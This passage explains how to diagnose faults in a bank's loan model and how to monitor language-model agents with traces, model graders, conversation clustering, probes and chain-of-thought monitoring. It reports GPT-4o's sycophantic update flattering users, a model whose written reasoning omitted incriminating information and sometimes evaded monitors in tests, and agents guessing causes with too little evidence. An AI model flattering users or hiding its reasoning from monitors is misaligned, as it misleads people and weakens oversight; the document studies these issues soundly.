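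Few teams draw these graphs by hand. An orchestration tool runs jobs in the right order, so it already needs a record of which job depends on which. In Luigi, an engineer lists in each task's code the other tasks that must finish first. In dbt, which builds tables from SQL queries, the engineer refers to input tables through a special function, and dbt assembles the graph from these references. Software can also extract the links afterwards, as *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) does from a database's catalogue and the text of its SQL definitions.

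The graph shows only the parts of the system that the tool can track. It may leave out a spreadsheet that a colleague sends by email, or a decision rule that another department keeps in its own software. A graph of whole tables also won't show which of a table's 30 columns the model reads.

In five of the seven sessions that Leest and colleagues held, participants had trouble following complicated dependencies. Two groups had lineage graphs, which their orchestration tools generated automatically. At one bank, the graph showed where the number of samples had dropped. The team then checked the filters at that stage and found the one responsible.

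A team at a financial technology company had no such graph and spent "a pretty busy two weeks" on one fault. Someone had changed a configuration where source data entered the system, and the effect passed through several stages before it appeared as a rise in false positives. A participant from the company described "rules before us, rules afterwards, rules between us". The company's version records may have held a useful clue, but nothing linked them to alerts. The two teams had different faults, so we can't tell from their accounts how much of the two weeks a graph would have saved.

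Linking the records can be simple. Suppose the bank makes 40 changes a week across its systems. The lineage graph might show that only six of them affect anything upstream of the loan decision, and the log might show that two of those six took effect just before approvals fell. An alert could automatically include those two. This method fails for slow faults, such as the filter that removed a quarter of a retailer's data for months before anyone noticed.

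### Replaying the bad week

The engineer now has two suspects, the new employment job and the new model. She runs the same 10,000 applications through all four combinations and gets these approval rates:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old employment job | 60% | 59% |
| New employment job | 51% | 47% |

With both old versions, this week's applicants would have had the usual approval rate of 60%, so a change in the applicants doesn't explain the fall.

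How much of the fall belongs to each release depends on which one the engineer changes first:

- If she changes the model first, approvals fall from 60% to 59%, so the model accounts for 1 point. Changing the job then takes them from 59% to 47%, another 12 points.
- If she changes the job first, it accounts for 9 points, from 60% to 51%. The model then accounts for 4, from 51% to 47%.

Averaging over both orders assigns (12 + 9) / 2 = 10.5 points to the job and (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 points to the model, which add up to the full 13. This is the same Shapley calculation that SHAP applies to features, but here it divides a change between two releases.

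Separately, the two releases would have caused drops of 9 points and 1 point, or 10 in total. The other 3 points appear only when the bank uses both. To find out why, the engineer opens some applications that the old versions approve and the new ones refuse. Many list an employment length of zero. The new data job restarts the count whenever someone signs a new contract with the same employer, and the new model gives more weight to employment length than the old one did.

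The averages help explain the fall, but they can mislead an engineer choosing a repair, who should read the four results directly. Switching back only the job would raise approvals from 47% to 59%, a gain of 12 points rather than the average of 10.5. Switching back only the model would raise them by 4 points, and most of the fall would remain.

A replay would also have helped P4, the lead data scientist who couldn't tell from outside whether the data or the model was causing trouble. But it can reproduce only what the bank has stored. If a job ran before its input file had arrived, a replay with the complete file will look normal. Faults that depend on server load may also disappear in a replay.

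Each additional suspected change doubles the number of combinations, so ten changes would require 1,024 results. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative that changes the parts in a single order, from causes to effects. For ten parts, this requires nine intermediate results, plus the results at the start and end. At the bank, the job comes before the model, so this method would assign 9 points to the job and 4 to the model. It saves computing time but doesn't show how the answer would differ in another order.

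### Changes that the bank can't switch back

The bank can rerun an old job, but it can't recreate last year's economy or applicants. Statistical methods can estimate what would have happened if only one outside condition had changed.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from two sets of data, such as applications from before and after a change. The user also supplies a causal graph showing which variables directly influence which. Unlike a lineage graph, it describes the world and not the software. At the bank, it might have arrows from age to employment length and from both of these to income. The graph splits the joint distribution into one part per variable:

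P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

Here PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of variable Xⱼ. Each part is a "causal mechanism", such as the distribution of income among people of a given age and employment length. The method replaces old mechanisms with new ones in every possible combination and computes the quantity of interest each time, for example average income. The contribution of mechanism j is

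φⱼ = Σ [ψ(T ∪ {j}) − ψ(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

The sum runs over every set T of the other mechanisms, and |T| is the size of T. ψ(T) is the quantity of interest when the mechanisms in T are new and the rest are old, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. With two mechanisms, the formula reduces to the average over the two orders from the replay.

This method can separate a source from its effects, which charts of single features cannot. If an advertising campaign attracts younger applicants, employment lengths and incomes will fall too. As long as people of a given age have the same careers and incomes as before, the method assigns the whole change to age. In the zero-income week, the applicants' ages and careers are normal but their recorded incomes are not, so the method would assign the change to income.

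Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems of two to five variables, where they knew the correct answer. The estimates were close when they used linear regression, which suited the simulated data. With 500 observations, the errors for all variables together averaged 0.29, while the shifts to be explained ranged from 1 to 5. Gradient boosted trees, which are more flexible, did worse. The researchers also applied the method to 30,718 US census records from 1994 to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. The method attributed nearly all of the difference to the occupations held by men and women with the same education. Nobody knows how much each factor truly contributed, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't test its accuracy.

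A shift in the data may not harm a model, so *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides up the change in performance instead. It uses the same averaging formula, but ψ is now the model's average loss, a measure of its errors. The method requires the model, labelled cases from before and after the shift, and a causal graph. To estimate the loss if only the age distribution had changed, it reweights the earlier cases. If people over 60 are now twice as common, each earlier case of someone over 60 counts twice.

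In one test, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using data from four hospitals in the Midwestern United States, then applied it to four in the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew age should matter. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Training on additional older patients from the Midwest then reduced the performance gap by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the Southern data, alone or combined with the Midwestern data, because only 250 Southern cases were available. The result is a good argument for finding the cause before retraining, although the researchers had planted this cause themselves and call the work a proof of concept.

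Both methods rely on a correct causal graph, and data alone generally can't provide one. Zhang and colleagues give a two-variable example in which the loss rises by the same amount whichever variable influences the other, but the correct explanation depends on the direction. When they gave their method the wrong direction, it attributed part of the rise to each mechanism. They also assume that the user has observed every relevant variable. For a bank with no record of factory closures, that assumption would fail whenever a closure raised defaults.

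Reweighting has another weakness when the cause is a data fault, because it can only give more weight to existing cases. Before the zero-income week, hardly any employed applicant had an income of zero, so there are almost no old cases to reweight. The bank would also have to wait a year for labels. Replaying the income job would be faster and would require no theory of how income affects repayment.

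None of the participants in the study by Leest and colleagues used causal graphs of this kind in production. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes how an analyst can identify root causes by ranking variables by their contributions. The highest-ranked cause may still be a successful campaign rather than a fault.

### Language-model agents as investigators

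An agent built on a language model can search for the cause itself, choosing which tables to open and which queries to run. Kwok and colleagues tested how well this works on faults in data pipelines. In one case, which resembles the silent failures of a loan model, a table of exchange rates serves the previous day's rates, so payments are converted incorrectly. A dashboard then shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no program reports an error.

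In the main comparison, each model attempted 64 tasks twice. The seven models that the researchers class as proprietary, all available in early July 2026, named the right source in 48% of attempts on average, with individual models ranging from 19.5% to 68.8%. Stronger models handled duplicate records and wrong joins fairly well, but all of them still struggled with missing values and renamed columns. Accuracy also fell as the number of steps between symptom and source grew, approaching zero at five steps, though few tasks were that long.

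About 18% of the correct answers had too little evidence, meaning the agent had inspected less than half of the path between the source and the symptom. In the revenue case, for example, an agent could look only at the dashboard figure and a log, then guess that exchange rates were the cause. All of these poorly supported answers came from tasks with an explicit error message or failed test, which could reveal the answer, and none came from the silent cases. However, the scoring recognises only one path per task, so it may count some sound investigations as guesses.

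Most other tests concern ordinary cloud software. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 faults in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service. On average, the models identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 59% of the shop cases and 49% of the ticket cases. The best results were 78% and 68%. GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis without complete evidence in about three in ten cases.

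The OpenRCA benchmark is harder. It consists of 335 failures in three companies' systems, and an answer counts only if every requested detail is right. These details can include the component, the reason and the time to within a minute. The best model in the original study solved 11.3%. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) raised this to between 40.6 and 43.9% by having conventional code find and summarise anomalies in the measurements, so that the language model reads only the summaries and chooses among the candidates. Earlier approaches with the same models solved at most 15.2%.

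Knowledge of past failures also helps. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) had a model extract rules from its earlier mistakes on one installation of a system, such as which measurements distinguish one fault from another. On a second installation, these rules raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 35.9%, while rules the researchers developed with a coding assistant raised it to 24.4%. Both installations had the same layout and kinds of fault, so the rules may not help another company. The agents were also given the half-hour that contained the failure, which engineers seldom know when a fault is silent.

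These percentages aren't comparable across benchmarks, because the tasks and scoring differ. None of the benchmarks tests whether an agent can tell if a trained model or its data is at fault, as the bank's engineer has to. Even the best agent in the pipeline test was wrong in about three attempts out of ten.

An agent could still save time if someone checks its answer before acting on it. If it identifies the employment job as the cause, the engineer can switch that job back in a replay and see whether approvals recover. If it identifies the new model instead, its answer would fail the check, because switching the model back would raise approvals only to 51%.

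### Choosing a response

Once the bank knows the size of the problem, it can respond in several ways, some of which don't require knowing the cause.

| Response | When it fits | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a fallback, such as manual review | The harm is continuing and the cause is unknown | The fault itself |
| Roll back to an old version | A recent release caused the fault and the old version still works | Decisions already made |
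| Repair the data | An engineer knows which values are wrong and can recompute them | The job that wrote them, unless someone fixes it too |
| Retrain the model | The data are correct and the world has changed for good | Faults in the data or the decision rule |

The Naveed and colleagues review also lists restricting what a system may do, changing its configuration and modifying its code.

The bank would probably combine several of these. On the day of the alert, it could have loan officers review every refusal. The faulty rate produces about 1,060 refusals a day, or roughly five for each of its 200 officers, which they could handle for a few days. After the replay, the engineer can roll back the employment job and keep the new model. The bank then rescores the week's applications with the correct employment lengths and contacts the people it wrongly refused, about 1,200 of them if no one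 was wrongly approved.

Rolling back isn't always possible. The new model might need a column that only the new job produces, or the new job might have fixed a different fault. In that case, the bank has to keep reviewing manually until someone repairs the new version.

After the rollback, approvals should settle near 59%, the rate in the replay. Chance alone can move a day's rate by about 2 points, so one day of data can distinguish 59% from 47% but not from 60%. If the rate stays at 53% for several days, either the applicants have changed or the diagnosis is incomplete, and the engineer should rerun the replay on the new applications.

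### How retraining absorbs a fault

Automatic retraining is the riskiest response to an unexplained alert, because it can make the alert go away without fixing anything.

Suppose the bank's software retrains the model whenever approvals leave the expected range. To prepare the training data, it runs the new employment job over past loans, which puts false zeros into records that go back years. The bank had lent to 500 people who really were new employees under an earlier, looser rule, and 15% of them defaulted. The faulty job also records zero for 1,000 long-serving employees, of whom 5% defaulted. The 1,500 people recorded with zero therefore include 75 + 50 = 125 who defaulted, or 8.3%.

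The retrained model learns that an employment length of zero means a risk of about 8%. The bank approves anyone below 10%, so the long-serving employees get loans again and the approval rate recovers. The alert stops, but the bank now also lends to people who have just started a job, 15% of whom will default. When someone eventually repairs the data job, the records of long-serving employees show their correct employment lengths again. The model still underestimates the risk of the newcomers, and the repair may then look like the cause of the losses.

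A temporary event can do similar damage even when all the data are correct. Suppose the government lets borrowers postpone payments for six months. Few borrowers default during that time, even those with heavy debts. If a bank retrains its model on data from those months, the model learns to treat heavy debt as fairly safe and approves too many risky loans once payments resume. The team that told Leest and colleagues about temporary events in its training data often had this problem.

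The bank can still retrain on a schedule if it adds safeguards. The software should run the data checks on the training data and should not start retraining while an alert remains unexplained. Before the release, an analyst should compare the old and new models' decisions on a week of known good applications. The bank should also keep the old model, along with the data and code that produced it, so it can switch back if the change turns out to be temporary.

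## Monitoring language models and agents

The bank's loan model returns one number per applicant, which the bank can compare with an outcome a year later. Suppose the bank also launches a language-model agent to assist applicants. The agent handles 10,000 conversations a week, searching the lending policy, looking up applications and writing replies.

A question such as "Why did the bank refuse my loan?" has many acceptable answers, so there is no single label to compare a reply with. Applicants can also ask about things nobody planned for. They may mention private matters such as an illness or a divorce, so the bank can't let its analysts read every conversation. A reply also depends on several earlier steps, any of which can go wrong.

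### Reading a trace

A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent received, did and wrote. In the zero-income week, an employed applicant might ask the assistant why the bank refused her.

| Step | What the trace records | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The applicant's question and the assistant's standing instructions | Instructions that contradict bank policy |
| Retrieval | Two passages from the lending policy | An outdated or irrelevant passage |
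| Tool call | A request for her application record | The wrong applicant number |
| Tool result | Six years of employment, an income of zero | A false value from the income job |
| Reply | An explanation that she has no income | A claim that the record doesn't support |

The reply is polite and consistent with both the policy and the record. Anyone who reads only the reply would approve it, but a credit analyst who reads the tool result would notice that it shows no income for a woman who has a job.

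Naveed and colleagues explain that a team has to judge retrieval separately from writing. Otherwise it can't tell whether a poor answer came from a missing document, an irrelevant one or the misuse of a good one. An agent can also reach a good final answer through needless steps or an unsafe action. For example, the assistant might open three other people's files before it finds the right one. The applicant would still get a correct answer, and the breach of privacy would appear only in the trace.

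If each conversation has six steps and an analyst needs a minute per step, reading the traces of a week's 10,000 conversations takes 1,000 hours. Ordinary code can do part of the work, such as checking that every tool call uses the logged-in user's applicant number. But Naveed and colleagues list automatically detecting violations across many steps as an open problem.

Most published work on monitoring such systems comes from vendors and other gray literature. In the 2026 review, these sources supply all the coverage of how agents carry out tasks, how well systems retrieve documents and how models reason, as well as most of the coverage of safety and the quality of generated text. Most of the sources on generative AI claim that a product works in production without reporting an evaluation. Sentry, for instance, claims a 10–15% rise in productivity and use by more than 600 engineers at Anthropic.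 The review does cite one live evaluation in this area, of Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful requests and answers.

### Grading replies with a second model

The bank can check replies in bulk with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions such as whether a reply promises a loan or states anything that isn't in the record. It can use code to answer some of these, such as whether a reply is too long. For vaguer questions, teams often use a second language model as a grader.

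The grader can make mistakes too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several versions of each check and keeps the version that best matches a person's grades. It measures coverage, which is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate, which is the share of good outputs that they reject.

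EvalGen was tested on two tasks, with 16 graded outputs provided for each. One task was to extract facts from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient calls without identifying anyone. On this task, EvalGen's checks rejected a third of the 27 bad outputs and 10% of the 57 good ones, so they matched the human grades on about 60 of the 84 outputs (71%). Passing every output would have matched the human grades on 57 (68%).

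The other task was to write 100 product descriptions, of which 49 were bad. The checks caught 73% of the bad ones but rejected 39% of the good ones. An earlier system that chose its criteria without human help caught only 49% of the bad ones, rejected the same share of good ones, and used more than twice as many checks. On the medical task, human help with the criteria reduced the number of checks from five to three but didn't increase the share of bad outputs caught.

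### High agreement, missed faults

Agreement is even less informative when faults are rare. Suppose a credit analyst and a model grader both judge 500 of the assistant's replies.

| | Analyst says good | Analyst says bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 485 | 7 |
| **Grader rejects** | 5 | 3 |

They agree on 488 of the 500 replies, or 97.6%, but the grader misses seven of the ten bad ones. Passing every reply would give 98% agreement and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

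κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.976, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both had given the same number of rejections but at random, about 0.965. The result is 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

This grader would be a poor filter because most bad replies would still reach applicants, but it could reveal a trend. At these rates, it would reject about 160 of 10,000 weekly replies if 200 were bad, and about 218 if 400 were bad. This works only if the grader can detect the new faults. For example, a grader that compares replies with the record would pass every false explanation in the zero-income week.

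Ten bad replies are also too few to measure coverage well. Catching three of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65%. Checking only the replies the grader rejected wouldn't help, because the missed faults are among those it passed. The analyst needs to check a larger random sample of passed replies or plant faults in stored replies, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

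### Criteria that change during grading

The human grades can also be unstable. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, most of them on a prompt that extracted well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift.

Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, while others reinterpreted an existing one. Two of them at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those where most items were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether a model that wasn't allowed to extract hashtags could turn "#Nike" into "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

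One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A grader tuned to those grades would learn a rule the person no longer believed in. At the bank, the analyst should record the rubric version used for each grade. When the rubric changes, she should regrade some old replies, or a change in her standards could look like a change in the assistant.

When asked whether the checks matched their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The sessions were short and didn't cover live use, so they can't show whether criteria stop changing after a few weeks. Some participants doubted that model graders would work in production at all, and one asked how to maintain the checks over time.

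Later tests show that better instructions or a stronger model may not fix a grader. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google's language models on recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. They tried eight other sets of instructions and found no significant improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it missed 16% of short harmful requests, compared with 9% for Flash.

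### Grouping conversations

A rubric covers only problems that someone has thought of. To find unexpected ones without having staff read private conversations, a company can have software group similar conversations and describe each group. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this:

1. A language model summarises each conversation by topic, leaving out private details. The system also notes facts such as the language and the number of turns.
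2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then groups them into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model gives each remaining cluster a title and a description, again without private details.
5. Another model reads these descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
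6. The system sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map. They can colour it by growth, for example, to see which topics are increasing.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that rate, the bank's 10,000 weekly conversations would cost about $5.

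Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, and banned them. The pattern was not visible in any single conversation. Anthropic also used Clio's clusters to find topics where its existing safety filters raised too many or too few alarms.

At the bank, a new cluster titled "applicants who say their recorded income is wrong" would point to the false zeros even if nobody had written a rule to check income. But suppose the system drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations to protect privacy. The analyst would then see the cluster if 60 of the 600 wrongly refused applicants complained to the assistant, but not if only 40 did.

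The privacy layers come with no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines whether outsiders could still extract private data, so a bank should commission its own test before trusting such a system with customers' financial data.

### User feedback and the sycophancy rollback

The bank could also let applicants rate each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings are easy to collect and cover every topic, but people tend to rate how much they like an answer. An applicant might give a thumbs-up to a reply promising that her next application will succeed.

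OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Tests on stored questions generally looked good, and in A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but no check in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test results, and it released the update.

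By Sunday, 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. The A/B tests counted the same kind of rating, so a high score couldn't show whether the replies had become more helpful or just more pleasing.

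This is OpenAI's own account and includes no test scores, but it shows that people can notice odd behaviour that a company's measurements miss. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when its measurements look good.

An engineer at the bank could test such an impression by asking the assistant each of several questions twice, once neutrally and once as an applicant who insists on a wrong answer, and counting how often the assistant gives in.

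### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A company that runs its own language model can also monitor the calculations inside it. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something from these activations, such as whether a customer is in financial distress.

To build this probe, an engineer would collect conversations, label which ones involve distress, run them through the model and save the activations from one layer. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), tens to hundreds of labelled examples can be enough, although they are almost always artificial. The simplest probe then calculates

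score = (1/n) × Σ w · xⱼ

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ the activations for token j, and w the weights that the probe has learned. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. The model has already computed the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds very little cost.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens works badly on long texts. Suppose ten tokens in a row about being unable to buy food score +4 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a message of 20 tokens, the average is (40 − 10) / 20 = 1.5. In a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the same ten tokens give an average of about −1, so a probe with a threshold of zero misses them. It works better to average over each stretch of ten tokens and use the highest result, which is +4 in both cases.

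A sparse autoencoder is another small network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often name a feature, such as "postal address", by looking at the texts that activate it. An engineer can then train a probe on the features instead of the raw activations.

### Probes at Google and Rakuten

Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google drew on their findings for the probes it has since deployed in Gemini. Their tests showed that a probe's design matters considerably.

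| Method | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | False alarms, harmless look-alikes | Harmful requests missed in long texts | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Probe using short stretches | 0.7% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader | 0.3% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The harmless requests that resemble harmful ones include questions about how a past security breach happened. The combined error also covers several other tests, and it weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request.

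The better probe performed almost as well as the language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Training a probe directly on long texts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive. Another design caught every harmful request in long texts, but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

Google's researchers also combined the two methods. The probe decides the clear cases, and the language model judges only the rest. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. At that rate, the language model would grade about 800 of the bank's 10,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) suggests that such combinations work because a probe and a separate classifier make more independent mistakes than two separate classifiers do, so one can catch what the other misses.

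These error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. Even a rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues also state that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes deployed for the agents of Rakuten, an online retail and services company. The probes use sparse-autoencoder features to detect personal information so that Rakuten can filter it out before later processing. When trained on artificial data, they worked much better on real data than other probes did. Goodfire reports that they cost 15 to 500 times less than a language-model grader of similar accuracy. Goodfire sells interpretability software and carried out the study with its customer, so an independent test would be more convincing.

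### From a score to an alarm

Researchers often rate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In one test of agents in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 harmful cases when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

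For example, suppose a probe ranks 78 of 1,000 harmless conversations above every harmful one and the other 922 below every harmful one. Its AUROC is 0.922, but a threshold that allows 50 false alarms would catch no harmful conversations.

Thresholds may also not carry over to new data. In the same test, thresholds meant to produce a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20%. According to the paper, the test was too small for firm conclusions because it included fewer than the planned minimum of 40 harmful cases. On two other benchmarks, the best monitors caught 64% and 72% of cases with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate.

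Each step an agent takes is another chance for a false alarm. If a probe has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, independently of the others, an agent that takes 20 harmless steps has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰). The bank should therefore measure false alarms per conversation.

Mistaken tool calls are especially hard to catch this way. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes set to detect 90% of them also flagged about 34% of correct calls on models with 70 billion parameters, and 50 to 60% on models with about 8 billion. If 20 of the assistant's 1,000 tool calls were wrong, a probe with the 34% rate would catch 18 and raise about 333 false alarms.

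### What a probe doesn't explain

A probe can flag a conversation that resembles examples people labelled as harmful, private or mistaken, but it doesn't identify the document, instruction or tool result that led to the problem. A named feature from a sparse autoencoder gives a better hint, but people chose the name, and the feature may also respond to other things. With either method, an engineer still has to read the trace to find the cause.

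In the zero-income week, a probe for mistaken tool calls should not raise an alert, because the assistant looks up the right applicant and reports what the record contains. The fault is in the job that wrote the record, and nothing about that job appears in the language model's input. The bank would catch the error if it applied its rule about employed applicants with no income to the tool result.

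### Written reasoning as a signal

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to ignore an instruction. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reported.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the developers intend. The company runs this monitoring whenever the publicly deployed model uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". OpenAI regards the model's training as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

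The same document states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from such tests, and that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the company takes the trend seriously and calls for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

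This makes another of its results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, but a model whose reasoning reveals less could also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. The overview doesn't include the share of real problems that the monitor catches.

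If the bank's assistant wrote out its reasoning, a worrying passage would be a good reason to open the trace, but a harmless one would be only weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The log of tool calls is more reliable than the written reasoning if separate software records what the assistant did.
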